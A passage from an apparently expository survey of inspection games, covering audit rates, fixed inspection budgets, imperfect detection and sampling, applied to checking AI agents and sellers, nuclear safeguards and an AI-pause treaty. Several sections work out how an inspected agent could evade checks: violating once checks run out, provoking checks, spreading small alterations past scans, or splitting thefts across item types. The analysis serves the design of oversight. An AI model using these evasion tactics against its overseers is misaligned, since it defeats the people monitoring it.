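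*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends leadership to an authority that faces many people at once. The "agents" are applicants for benefits or credit, not AI systems. Each applicant has a true type, such as a level of assets, and reports a type that determines the payment. The authority commits to an audit rate for each possible report, and an audited liar pays a penalty.

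In one of their examples, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4, and an audit costs the authority 1. Compared with honesty, lying gains an applicant 1 if there is no audit and loses 3 if there is one, so the threshold audit rate is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

Das and colleagues break ties in the opposite way to Maschler, assuming that indifferent applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority. At an audit rate of exactly 25%, everyone then claims the higher payment and the authority's payoff is 0.25. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the payoff is close to 1.875. The authority can get as close to 1.875 as it likes but can never reach it, so no audit policy is exactly optimal. Their algorithm finds a policy whose payoff is within any chosen distance of the upper limit,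 in time proportional to the square of the number of types.

With more than two types of applicant, getting everyone to tell the truth may cost the authority too much. Applicants below a cut-off then all overclaim, while those above it all tell the truth. In simulations with three types, when most applicants were already entitled to the highest payment, the authority did best by letting everyone claim it. An AI marketplace could similarly decide that a small, common substitution isn't worth preventing.

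A heavier penalty or a cheaper audit provably never hurts the authority. If the penalty doubles, the authority can halve its audit rates and applicants will report exactly as before. This generalises the result for the buyer's deposit. An authority that doesn't know how common each type is can learn good rates over many rounds, and its average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero.

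Das and colleagues prove that the authority does no better by adjusting its rates after seeing how many people make each claim, provided that penalties rise no faster than payments in proportion. Adjusting matters more when the authority has a fixed audit budget, because each lie then makes the others less likely to be audited. In the two-type example, suppose the authority can audit only a fifth of all applicants. If everyone is honest, half of them claim the higher payment, and it can audit 40% of those claims, which is enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the higher payment, it can audit only 20%, which is too few. Das and colleagues show that when the budget is at or below the threshold, which is a quarter of all applicants in this example, no audit policy can rule out the outcome in which everyone lies.

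All of these results assume accurate audits and a population so large that no individual affects the totals. Both assumptions may fail in a marketplace where a few large AI providers do most of the work.

### Rarer checks and larger payments

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, a user pays an AI provider to generate text, and the provider may secretly run a cheaper model. The user first sees a rough signal of quality, such as the length of the answer, and can then pay for a closer evaluation. The user cannot fine the provider, so it has to motivate the provider by paying for good results.

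In a small example from the paper, the provider can use one of two models. The bad model costs the provider nothing and is worth nothing to the user, while the good model costs 1 and is worth 2. The first signal reveals nothing, but the user can pay 1 for an inspection that reveals which model the provider used. If the user always inspects and pays the provider 1 for the good model, the user is left with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

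The user can instead commit to inspecting at random. If it inspects one job in ten and pays 10 when it finds the good model, the provider still expects to receive 1, but the user's average inspection cost falls to 0.1 and its payoff rises to 0.9. Inspecting one job in a thousand and paying 1,000 raises the payoff to 0.999. Theorem 5.1 of the paper generalises this result to any contract that pays for random inspections. The user can always do better by inspecting less often and raising the payment in proportion. Its payoff approaches what it would get if inspection were free, but no contract reaches that limit, so none is optimal.

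The paper calls contracts near the limit impractical because they offer enormous payments with probabilities close to zero. The largest possible payment would exceed any real user's budget, and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse a contract that almost always pays nothing. These contracts resemble Becker's policy of rare but enormous punishments, except that they use rewards instead of fines.

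Rare inspections also make the commitment harder to believe. When the one-in-a-thousand draw comes up, the user has to spend 1 on an inspection and then pay out 1,000, so it would save 1,001 by pretending that the draw hadn't come up. Raising a seller's deposit doesn't create this problem, because the buyer saves 5 cents by skipping a check however large the deposit is.

Two restrictions each guarantee that an optimal contract exists. The first drops the commitment to an inspection rate, so the user inspects at random only when it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The second keeps the commitment but forbids paying more after an inspection than without one, which suits work such as code, where inspection mostly finds faults. Under either restriction, random inspection never does worse than a fixed rule, and in some cases it does strictly better, even without commitment.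 But in the two-model example, the second restriction removes the entire gain from random inspection. If the user inspected one job in ten and paid 10 after each inspection, it would also have to pay 10 for every job it didn't inspect, so its best policy is again to inspect every job and earn nothing.

The paper also shows that unrestricted commitment can reduce the user's expected payments by at most the average cost of inspecting every job, compared with the best contract that uses a fixed inspection rule.

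To test adaptive inspection, the paper calculated contracts from benchmark data on three older OpenAI models. Under the best contract, the user inspects short answers, pays 47 cents for those that human judges preferred to a reference answer, and pays 3 cents for long answers without inspecting them. The user's expected payoff is $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract where inspection can't depend on the first signal. The contracts used fixed inspection rules and the test involved no live providers, so the results do not measure what a user would gain by committing to a random inspection rate.

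## Spreading a limited number of inspections over time and counterparts

A buyer that commits to checking 20% of its jobs may check four out of ten one day and none the next. Many inspectors can't let the number vary like that. A treaty may allow a fixed number of visits a year, or an operator may give an AI agent enough computing time to re-check two stages of a ten-stage task. The main drawback of using a check is then that the inspector has one fewer for later. If the inspectee can count the checks, it knows when none are left.

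### A fixed number of checks

Dresher's inspector has *m* inspections to use over *n* periods. He solved the game for an inspectee that intends a single violation and for one that violates as often as it can. Von Stengel extended the game to any number *k* of intended violations, with rewards that can differ. The periods could be the rounds of a long task that one AI agent does for another.

In each round, the inspector decides whether to use a check while the inspectee decides whether to violate. If both act in the same round, the inspector catches the violation and the game ends. Otherwise they play the next round, perhaps with one fewer check or one fewer intended violation. Let *r* be the reward for the next violation and *b* the penalty as a multiple of that reward. In the notation of the single-round game, *b* = *f*/*g*, so *b* is 4 for the seller that gains 4 cents by cheating and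 loses 16 cents if caught.

The inspector's expected payoff is *v*(*n*, *m*, *k*) when *n* rounds, *m* checks and *k* intended violations remain. The basic game is zero-sum, so the table lists only the inspector's payoffs.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | *v*(*n*−1, *m*−1, *k*) | *b* × *r* |
| Inspector does not check | *v*(*n*−1, *m*, *k*) | *v*(*n*−1, *m*, *k*−1) − *r* |

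If the inspector has a check for every remaining round, the inspectee complies and *v* is 0. If the inspector has no checks left, the inspectee violates in every round until it has carried out all *k* violations. Working backwards from these two cases solves the rest of the game.

Suppose there are three rounds, one check and one intended violation, with *r* = 1 and *b* = 1. With two rounds left and the check unused, let the inspector use it in the next round with probability *p*. Violating in that round earns the inspectee (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average. Complying earns *p*, because the inspectee can violate safely in the last round if the inspector has just used the check. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, where the inspectee's expected gain is 1/3.

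In the first of the three rounds, violating earns 1 − 2*p*, as before. Complying earns 1 if the inspector uses its check and 1/3 if it doesn't, so the inspectee is indifferent between the two when *p* = 1/4. The inspector therefore checks the first round with probability 1/4 and, if the check is still unused, the second with probability 1/3. Over the whole game, the inspector uses its check in the first, second and third rounds with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

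Von Stengel found a formula for any number of rounds and checks. Let

*s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m*−*i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *m*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. As long as there are more rounds than checks and at least one check remains, the inspector checks the current round with probability

*p* = *s*(*n*−1, *m*−1)/*s*(*n*, *m*).

The value of the game is −*t*/*s*(*n*, *m*), where *t* is the sum of the reward for the first violation times C(*n*−1, *m*), the reward for the second times C(*n*−2, *m*), and so on. With three rounds and one check, *s*(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and *s*(2, 0) = 1, so the inspection probability is again 1/4. The value is −2/4.

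For a ten-round task with two checks, *s*(10, 2) = *b*² + 10*b* + 45 and *s*(9, 1) = *b* + 9. If the inspectee intends one violation with a reward of 1, *t* = C(9, 2) = 36.

| Penalty relative to reward (*b*) | Inspection probability in the first round | Value to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/45 = 20% | −36/45 = −0.80 |
| 1 | 10/56 = 18% | −36/56 = −0.64 |
| 4 | 13/101 = 13% | −36/101 = −0.36 |
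| 10 | 19/245 = 8% | −36/245 = −0.15 |

When *b* is 0, a caught inspectee loses only its chance to violate later, as when a buyer can dismiss a seller but not fine it. Every pair of rounds is then equally likely to receive the two checks. With a heavier penalty, a smaller chance of a check is enough in the early rounds, so the inspector can save more checks for later.

Violating is profitable at all of these probabilities. At *b* = 4, violating in the first round earns the inspectee 0.87 × 1 − 0.13 × 4, or about 0.36. Waiting for the inspector to run out of checks is worth the same, so the inspectee has no reason to violate at once. In the single-round game, complying earned the inspectee nothing, so deterring it at *b* = 4 required an inspection rate of 20%.

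When *b* is 1, an inspectee that violates as often as possible has an expected gain of 120/56, or about 2.1, compared with 10 if there were no checks. But if it needs three successful violations and only the third yields any gain, its expected gain falls to 21/56, or about 0.38. An agent that had to copy a secret key in three parts, one per round, would be in this position, as would a plant operator who needed several thefts to collect enough material for a bomb.

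### Why the inspector can ignore past violations

The inspector can calculate its inspection probability *p* without knowing *k*, the number of violations still to come, although the table seems to require this. The formula for *p* uses only the numbers of remaining rounds and checks, so the inspector can apply it even though in practice it learns nothing about the rounds it didn't check. If the inspectee has already carried out all its violations, every strategy is equally good, so the inspector loses nothing by acting as if another violation were coming.

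This is why Dresher's two cases have the same inspection probabilities. Dresher calculated only the values, and von Stengel suggests that he would have noticed the match if he had also calculated the probabilities.

Von Stengel also proves that the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. Suppose an agent is copying a key in two parts. The first part is worth 1 to it, the second is worth 4, and it loses 4 if caught copying either. With two rounds and one check left, the correct inspection probability is 1/(2 + *b*), where *b* is the penalty relative to the reward for the next violation. If the agent has not yet copied the first part, *b* is 4 and the inspector should check with probability 1/6. If it has, *b* is 1 and the probability should be 1/3. The inspector can't tell whether the agent has copied the first part, so it doesn't know which probability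 to use. Raising the penalty for copying the second part to 16 would make *b* equal to 4 in both cases, so 1/6 would be correct in either.

The seller in the running example meets this condition because its gain and loss are the same on every job. If a marketplace also made a caught seller repay its earlier gains, the condition would fail, because the penalty for the next violation would depend on how many earlier violations had succeeded.

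### What happens when the checks run out

As in the single-round game, an inspector who can commit to its probabilities in advance uses the same ones as an inspector who cannot. Von Stengel proves that the inspectee then complies as long as any checks remain. Once none remain, it violates in every remaining round, up to *k* times. Maschler had found this for a single intended violation.

All of the inspector's losses therefore come at the end. In the ten-round task with *b* = 1, the value of −36/56 means there is a 64% chance that the inspector uses both checks before the last round and the inspectee then violates. When *b* is 10, the inspector can use its checks more slowly, and the chance falls to 15%.

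The benefit of a larger penalty again depends on whether the inspector can commit. Suppose a caught violation still does the inspector half as much harm as an uncaught one, perhaps because it shows that the treaty has failed. By von Stengel's formulas, an inspector who cannot commit expects a payoff of −0.89 in the ten-round task whether the penalty *b* is 1 or 10, so Tsebelis's result also holds in this longer game. An inspector who can commit expects −0.64 when *b* is 1 and −0.15 when *b* is 10.

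A fixed budget also gives an inspectee a reason to attract checks while it is complying. If the buyer uses one of its two checks in the first round and finds nothing wrong, it has one check for the remaining nine. At *b* = 4, the seller's expected gain from a single violation then rises from 36/101 of the reward (1.4 cents) to 8/13 (2.5 cents). A seller would therefore profit from provoking checks if it could do so by delivering a correct result late or in an odd format. The buyer can avoid this by choosing the rounds at random and ignoring any signal that a seller can produce while complying. This follows from von Stengel's formulas, but he does not discuss provoked checks.

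The calculation changes if a seller can keep operating after being caught. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm that produces one truckload of toxic waste a day. It can pay for legal disposal or dump the load in a river, and it pays a fine each time an inspector catches it dumping. The firm's choice on one day has no effect on later days, so each day is like a separate one-round game. The inspector therefore inspects with the same probability every day until its checks run out, however many days remain. If legal disposal costs half as much as the fine, an inspector with one check for 20 days should use it on the first day with probability one half.

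For the buyer, that constant probability is 20%. If the seller complies until both checks are used and then cheats, it can cheat safely on an average of 2.4 of the ten jobs. If the buyer dismisses a caught seller and uses von Stengel's probabilities instead, the average is 1.2.

### Hidden checks and constant rates

The seller profits from a fixed inspection budget only because it can see when the budget runs out. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish on-site inspections, which the inspectee observes, from remote surveillance, which it may not notice. An AI buyer can often choose between the two. The seller notices a check when the buyer asks for intermediate results, but not when the buyer re-runs the job on its own computers.

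Suppose the buyer secretly picks two of the ten jobs at random to check. The seller then faces a 20% chance of a check on each job, just enough to deter it from cheating. If it cheats on the first job without being caught, it learns that both checks are still to come in the remaining nine, so the risk rises to 22%. But the buyer must dismiss a seller it catches, because a seller that stayed on would know that only one check was left and could profit from cheating on the later jobs.

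A secret selection is harder for the seller to trust because the buyer could skip the checks. The buyer could publish an encrypted list of the chosen jobs before the task starts and release the key when the task ends, but neither this nor a public draw would prove that the buyer had carried out the checks.

A constant random rate works even if the seller sees every check. If the buyer checks each job with an independent probability of 20%, knowing whether one job was checked doesn't help the seller predict whether the next will be. The table compares the arrangements at *b* = 4 when the buyer commits and the seller complies whenever it is indifferent. All of them allow an average of two checks per ten jobs.

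| Arrangement | Bad results per ten jobs | Seller's gain per ten jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Two visible checks, caught seller dismissed | 1.2 | 4.8 cents |
| Two visible checks, caught seller stays | 2.4 | 9.7 cents |
| Two hidden checks, caught seller dismissed | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 20% rate without a cap | 0 | 0 |

If each bad result costs the buyer 50 cents, the buyer loses 59 cents per ten jobs with two visible checks, even if it dismisses a seller it catches. Checking at the constant rate avoids that loss for the same average spending on checks. But it has a 32% chance of requiring more than two checks in ten jobs, so the buyer needs some reserve.

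A large buyer can pool its reserve across many tasks. If it checks each of 1,000 jobs with 20% probability, it would expect to make 200 checks, and an allotment of 240 would run out less than once in a thousand times. An operator therefore protects its agents better by letting them all draw on a shared pool of checks than by giving each its own small allowance. These comparisons come from the running example, and nobody has tested them on AI agents.

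A buyer that can't hide its checks or exceed its budget can still conceal how many checks it has left. In the last round, the seller complies if it sees at least a one-in-five chance that the buyer has a check left. A seller that has done many tasks for the same buyer may have learned its usual budget, so the buyer would have to vary the budget from task to task.

### Dividing checks among several counterparts

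An inspector may also have to divide its checks among several inspectees in the same round. In 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or roughly two for each (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) treat dividing such work among states as a game with many players and ask what it takes to deter every state.

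In the simplest case, the inspector needs enough checks to reach every inspectee's deterrence threshold. If ten sellers are each deterred by a 20% chance of inspection, the inspector needs an average of two checks per round. The inspector must check a seller more often if it has more to gain from cheating or less to lose from being caught, and checking all sellers equally often would waste checks on the others.

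Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, found that the best way to divide effort depends on how the chance of detection rises with it. If each extra unit of effort raises that chance by more than the last, the inspector should concentrate on one randomly chosen inspectee. If each unit adds less than the last, the inspector should spread the effort over all inspectees.

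For example, suppose a buyer has one hour to check two sellers, and its chance of finding a seller's violation is the square of the fraction of the hour it spends on that seller. Spending half an hour on each gives it a 25% chance of catching a given seller's violation, while spending the full hour on one seller chosen at random gives it a 50% chance. Re-running a computation fits this case if the buyer learns little until the run is complete. If the chance is instead the square root of the fraction, half an hour on each gives 71%, so splitting the hour is better. Reading logs may be closer to this second case if the first few entries are the most informative.

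*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) proves that more resources can leave an inspector worse off when the inspectee can violate at any of several sites. The effect resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow traffic.

Suppose an AI agent could steal from a code repository or a payment system, but not both in the same round. It gains 10 from the repository or 6 from the payment system. If caught, it keeps what it stole but loses 20. Both thefts harm the inspector equally, and a check where the theft occurs prevents all of that harm. If the inspector can average 0.19 checks per round, it makes them all at the repository. The agent still steals there every time, because it expects to gain 6.2, compared with 6 from the unchecked payment system, and the inspector catches 19% of the thefts.

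With 0.3 checks per round, the inspector in equilibrium checks the repository 25% of the time and the payment system 5%. The agent now expects to gain 5 from either theft and chooses each half the time. The inspector catches only 15% of thefts, because half of them now target the payment system, which it rarely checks. With more than 0.8 checks per round, the inspector can deter both thefts completely. An inspector who could commit to leaving extra checks unused would never be worse off for having them.

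### Two agents and one check per round

Sometimes the penalties are too small for the inspector to deter everyone at once, as in the earlier example where a buyer with one check per round faced two sellers and both always cheated.

*Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) shows that an inspector can do much better by committing to a plan that depends on past checks. Two agents face one inspector for an unlimited number of rounds. An agent that commits a violation gains 1 if it isn't caught and loses *b* if it is, where *b* is less than 1. If the agents cared only about the current round, the inspector could deter just one of them, by inspecting it at a rate of 1/(1 + *b*). Because they also care about future rounds, the inspector can reward an agent for good behaviour by leaving it unchecked later.

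In the best plan, both agents start with the same number of tokens and a 50% chance of a check. An agent that passes a check gains tokens, and the unchecked agent loses some. The inspector then checks the richer agent less often, because that agent would lose more if caught cheating. The unchecked agent has done nothing wrong, but rewarding it would not discourage it from cheating, since it would get the same reward if it had cheated.

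This continues until one agent has no tokens left. The inspector then checks that agent with probability 1/(1 + *b*) in every round, which is enough to deter it. This leaves a probability of *b*/(1 + *b*) for checking the other agent. Once the other agent passes another check, it enters a cycle in which it complies for several rounds, then violates in one round with no risk of a check. When *b* is 0.7 and the agents value each round at 90% of the one before, the condition for compliance implies that one such round in every eight is enough to make the agent comply in the other seven.

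At those values, violations lower the inspector's total payoff by 0.36, with later violations counting for less. The loss would be 7.456 under the best version of an older scheme with three levels of scrutiny, and 10 if one agent violated in every round.

The plan depends on a severe threat. If the inspector catches one agent violating, it must check that agent in every future round, which leaves the other agent free to cheat. The inspector would have good reason to abandon this punishment if it could. The agents must also keep the same identity from round to round, or an agent that is caught could escape by registering under a new name.

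### Finding violations in time

In Dresher's game, the inspector can catch a violation only by checking in the round when it happens. In other games the inspector can find it later, but that may be too late to be useful. Nuclear safeguards aim to deter violations "by the risk of early detection", a phrase Avenhaus and Krieger quote. Once a state has turned stolen material into a weapon, detection no longer prevents the harm, and other governments may find it harder to impose a penalty.

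The IAEA bases its requirements for timely detection on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

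The agency's inspection goal for a facility therefore has a quantity part and a timeliness part. For the timeliness part, inspectors check periodically to rule out the abrupt diversion of one "significant quantity", such as 8 kg of plutonium. A state could also take the same amount in small steps over a longer period, as in von Stengel's game with several violations. The glossary suggests looking for such gradual diversion in the material accounts.

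Researchers have modelled timeliness in two main ways. In some games, including the one in *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001), the inspector must find the violation within a critical time. In others, the harm grows with every day the violation goes undetected.

*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) analyses a plant where inspectors take a full inventory at the start and end of each year and can visit once in between. If they always visit at mid-year, an operator who starts stealing immediately afterwards goes undetected for six months, until the next inventory. A random date reduces the average time to detection to about 37% of the year, or 4.4 months.

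The best way to randomise a single yearly visit is to make some dates more likely than others. With four evenly spaced dates, inspectors should visit on the first with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 5/12. They should never use the fourth, because the inventory soon afterwards would expose any late theft. Even with perfect randomisation, the detection delay of 4.4 months is longer than the conversion time for plutonium in spent fuel, so a plant that stores spent fuel would need more than one visit a year.

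For AI agents, the time limit may depend on how long the inspector can still impose the penalty. Suppose a seller can withdraw its deposit and final payment *w* rounds after a job, and each reading of its logs reveals every violation from the last *w* rounds. If the buyer reads the logs with probability *p* in each round, it finds a particular violation in time with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*w*, which must reach 20% to deter the seller. The buyer then needs to read the logs in 2.2% of rounds if *w* is ten, 4.4% if *w* is five, and 20% if *w* is one. A marketplace can therefore reduce the need for checks by holding deposits and payments longer. Holding the money would not help if the seller had copied a password and used it within minutes.

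The time limit for detecting a violation can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause development of the most capable AI. The weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that begins 24 months in would need only 5.74 months. Each country gains 0.7 from an undetected advance and loses 1.5 if its rival discovers it in time. Deterrence therefore requires a 32% chance of timely discovery, using the same formula, *g*/(*g* + *f*), as in the single-round game. Monitoring would have to become about twice as intensive by month 24 to keep that chance constant. After month 18.9, it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8.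 Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

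## Inspections that miss violations or raise false alarms

The inspection rates so far assume that a check always exposes a violation and never flags an honest inspectee. Real checks can fail in both ways. A buyer that re-runs a job and compares the two outputs may miss a seller whose cheaper model happened to reach the right answer, or flag an honest seller because two machines rounded a number differently. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that inspecting a violator exposes the violation. The false alarm rate, *α*, is the chance that an inspection flags an honest inspectee.

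### Statistical tests against an opponent

Safeguards inspectors treat missed violations and false alarms as a problem in hypothesis testing. They start from the hypothesis that the inspectee complied, take measurements, and raise an alarm if the results would be too unlikely under that hypothesis. A doctor testing for a disease can make the same two mistakes, but the patient doesn't choose whether to have the disease. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that in an inspection the two hypotheses, compliance and violation, are choices of the inspectee rather than "states of nature."

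The inspectee also influences the data by choosing how to violate. The 2002 handbook chapter by Avenhaus and colleagues, as summarised in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), handles this in two steps. The first step assumes that the inspectee has decided to violate and the inspector has fixed *α*. The inspectee picks the method that the inspector's test is most likely to miss, and the inspector picks the test that does best against that choice. This gives the highest *d* the inspector can guarantee for each *α*. In the second step, the inspector chooses *α* and the inspectee chooses how often to violate.

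Only the second step involves payoffs. Avenhaus and Krieger note that medical and biological researchers fix *α* by convention, whereas a false alarm under a treaty can have serious consequences for both sides. The IAEA keeps *α* low, typically around 1% according to its glossary, to limit the number of false anomalies its staff must investigate.

### How errors change the deterrence threshold

Suppose the buyer in the running example checks with probability *p*. A seller that violates gains *g* unless the buyer checks and the check finds the violation, which happens with probability *pd*. Its expected payoff is therefore *g* − *pd*(*g* + *f*). A seller that complies now has something to lose too. If a false alarm costs it *f*, its expected payoff is −*pαf*. Complying is at least as good as violating when

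−*pαf* ≥ *g* − *pd*(*g* + *f*), so *p* ≥ *g*/(*d*(*g* + *f*) − *αf*).

The last step requires the denominator to be positive. If it isn't, no inspection rate deters the seller. With *g* = 4 and *f* = 16, the thresholds are as follows.

| Detection probability (*d*) | False alarm rate (*α*) | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
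| 0.2 | 0.1 | none is high enough |

In the last row, the formula gives 4/2.4, or 167%, so even checking every job would not deter cheating. The seller would expect to break even by cheating and to lose 1.6 cents to false alarms by being honest. With a false alarm rate of 0.1, a buyer that checks every job needs a detection probability of at least 28% to deter cheating.

The formula combines two published results. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the inspection rate without false alarms, *g*/(*d*(*g* + *f*)). Avenhaus gives a condition that includes false alarms, for an inspector who always checks. He assumes that a false alarm costs the inspectee less than a correct one. In the running example, a false alarm costs slightly more, 20 cents instead of 16, because the honest seller has also spent 4 cents more on computing. Using 20 cents for false alarms would raise the 48% to 50%.

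Missed violations also make cheating more common when the buyer cannot commit to an inspection rate. A check that catches half of violations prevents only half the harm on average, so the equilibrium violation rate is *c*/(*dL*), or 20% instead of 10%. Without false alarms, halving *d* doubles both the inspection rate and the violation rate, and raises the buyer's average loss from 5 cents to 10.

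If *d* is below 20%, the seller cheats every time, whatever the buyer does. If *d* is between 10% and 20%, the buyer should still check every job, because each check prevents more than 5 cents of harm on average.

False alarms also reduce what honest sellers earn. With *d* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.1, a buyer checking 48% of jobs flags nearly 5% of honest ones, and an honest seller loses an average of 0.76 cents of its 2-cent profit.

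A follow-up test can prevent most of that loss. In some of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, an investigation settles every alarm correctly, so an innocent inspectee bears only the burden of the investigation. If a marketplace re-ran each disputed job and the delay cost an honest seller 1 cent, the required inspection rate would fall from 48% to about 40%. But the follow-up cannot catch violations that the first check missed. With *d* = 0.2, the required rate would still be slightly above 100%.

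### Where to set the alarm

Many tests produce a score, and the inspector has to decide how high a score justifies an alarm. Suppose the inspector compares two outputs and computes a discrepancy score, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Honest sellers score 0 on average and cheats score 2. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more cheats but also flags more honest sellers.

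| Alarm level | *α* | *d* | Inspection rate needed | Honest jobs flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | none is high enough | – |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 42% | 9 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 28% | 44 |
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 35% | 173 |

An alarm level near 1 requires the fewest checks but flags almost five times as many honest jobs as a level of 2. At a level of 0, honest sellers would lose an average of 2.8 cents per job to false alarms, more than their profit, so they would leave the market. A buyer willing to check every job could set the level at about 2.8 and flag only two honest jobs in 1,000. More checking can therefore reduce false accusations, because the buyer can then deter cheating with a stricter standard of proof.

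False alarms also give the inspector a reason not to check. In Avenhaus's model, checking is free, but an inspector who expects compliance would rather skip the check than risk a false alarm, so some violation remains in equilibrium. Under inspector leadership, the inspector always checks and credibly announces the false-alarm probability *α* in advance. He can set *α* so that the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, and the inspectee then complies.

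### Sampling a large number of items

A nuclear store may hold thousands of containers, far more than inspectors can measure. They measure a random sample and count finding even one defective container as a detection. To detect tampering, they must both select an altered container and recognise that something is wrong with it.

A manual from the IAEA gives a formula for the sample size. Suppose a store holds *N* items, each containing an amount *x* of material, and an operator wants to steal a total of *M*. If it empties each item it touches, it must alter *M*/*x* of them. If inspectors sample *n* items, each altered one escapes selection with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^(*M*/*x*). Setting this equal to *β*, the largest acceptable chance of missing the theft, gives

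*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(*x*/*M*)), rounded up.

In one of the manual's examples, a store has 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. Stealing 8 kg would mean emptying about 21 of them, and inspectors need to check 48 containers for a 95% chance of finding an empty one. In another example, a plant has 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and a theft of 1,500 kg would involve 75 items. Inspectors need to check 470 items for the same chance of detection, only 4% of the total.

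An agent that receives 100 code modules from another agent can use the same method. If five modules contain alterations, the formula gives 45.07, which rounds up to 46. The exact calculation needs one fewer. With 45 checks, the chance of missing all five is

(55/100) × (54/99) × (53/98) × (52/97) × (51/96) = 4.6%.

With 44 checks it would be 5.1%. The number of checks depends heavily on how many modules the other agent altered.

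| Altered modules out of 100 | Checks for a 95% chance of selecting one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 78 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 13 |

The same figures apply to 100 log entries. Sampling suits violations that leave many traces, such as overcharging by a small amount on many transactions. It works poorly against an agent that needs only one back door or one stolen password. A thief of nuclear material has to take enough for a bomb, and so has to alter some minimum number of containers. Software attacks often have no such minimum, and checking 45 of 100 modules would miss a single altered one 55% of the time.

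An inspectee that profits from every alteration can gain more by making more of them, but it is then more likely to be caught. Suppose a seller saves 4 cents on each module that it writes with a cheaper model, and the buyer reads 20 of the 100 modules, chosen at random. If the buyer finds any cheap module, the seller loses its savings and another 10 cents. The seller's expected gain is 1.2 cents with one cheap module, 1.5 with two and 1.2 with three, so it would write two. If the extra loss were above 16 cents, it would write none.

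The IAEA commonly plans samples for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of selecting an altered item, according to its glossary. If inspectors always check, recognise every altered item and raise no false alarms, a 20% chance deters an inspectee only if its possible gain is less than a quarter of its possible loss. The gain must be less than the loss for a 50% chance to deter, and less than nine times the loss for a 90% chance. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore object to using one detection probability for states with different incentives. They quote the statistician Carl Bennett, who called such attempts a search for "a technical solution of a political problem".

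### Large changes or many small ones

The sample-size formula assumes that an inspector recognises every altered item in the sample. Small changes are harder to recognise, so an inspectee may be less likely to be caught if it alters more items slightly. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, calculate detection probabilities for the whole range from emptying a few items to removing a little from many, and report the lowest probability.

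Suppose an operator wants to steal two containers' worth of material from a store of 100 identical containers. Inspectors measure 20 of them with a standard error of 10%, and raise an alarm if a container appears to be short by at least 30%, or three standard errors. The formula in the paper gives these results.

| Containers altered | Missing from each | Chance that a measurement reveals it | Overall chance of detection |
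|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 5 | 40% | 95% | 66% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 19% |
| 40 | 5% | 0.4% | 3% |

The operator would do badly by altering five containers and very well by altering 40, which inspectors would detect only 3% of the time. Inspectors can respond by measuring a few containers much more precisely. If they measure five of the 20 with an error of 0.5%, the chance of detecting the 40-container plan rises to 93%. The operator's best plan is then to empty two containers, which inspectors would detect 36% of the time.

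For code, a similar combination would be a quick automated scan of many modules and a close reading of a few. An agent that made large changes would risk being caught by the scan, and one that spread small changes across many modules would risk being caught by the close reading. An inspector that used only the scan would measure its success on obvious violations, and could badly overestimate its chances of catching an agent that knows how the scan works.

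An inspectee can also spread a violation over different kinds of items. The IAEA's manual shows that this gains nothing if the operator empties every item it touches and inspectors have used the formula for each kind. The operator is more likely to escape detection within each kind, but the chances of escaping in all of them multiply to about the same *β*.

Bevill and colleagues show that spreading a violation across different groups of items can help the operator when the sampling plan is less uniform. Their invented but realistic enrichment plant holds cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders. One enriched cylinder holds slightly less than the operator needs, so taking all the material from that group would mean altering at least two cylinders. The operator instead takes nearly all the contents of one enriched cylinder, with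 an 8.8% risk of detection, and makes up the difference from the depleted stock. The total risk is 11.2%. An agent that delivers code, configuration files and logs could split a violation in the same way, so the inspector needs to calculate the chance of detecting a violation across the whole delivery.

### When the inspected code is not the code that runs

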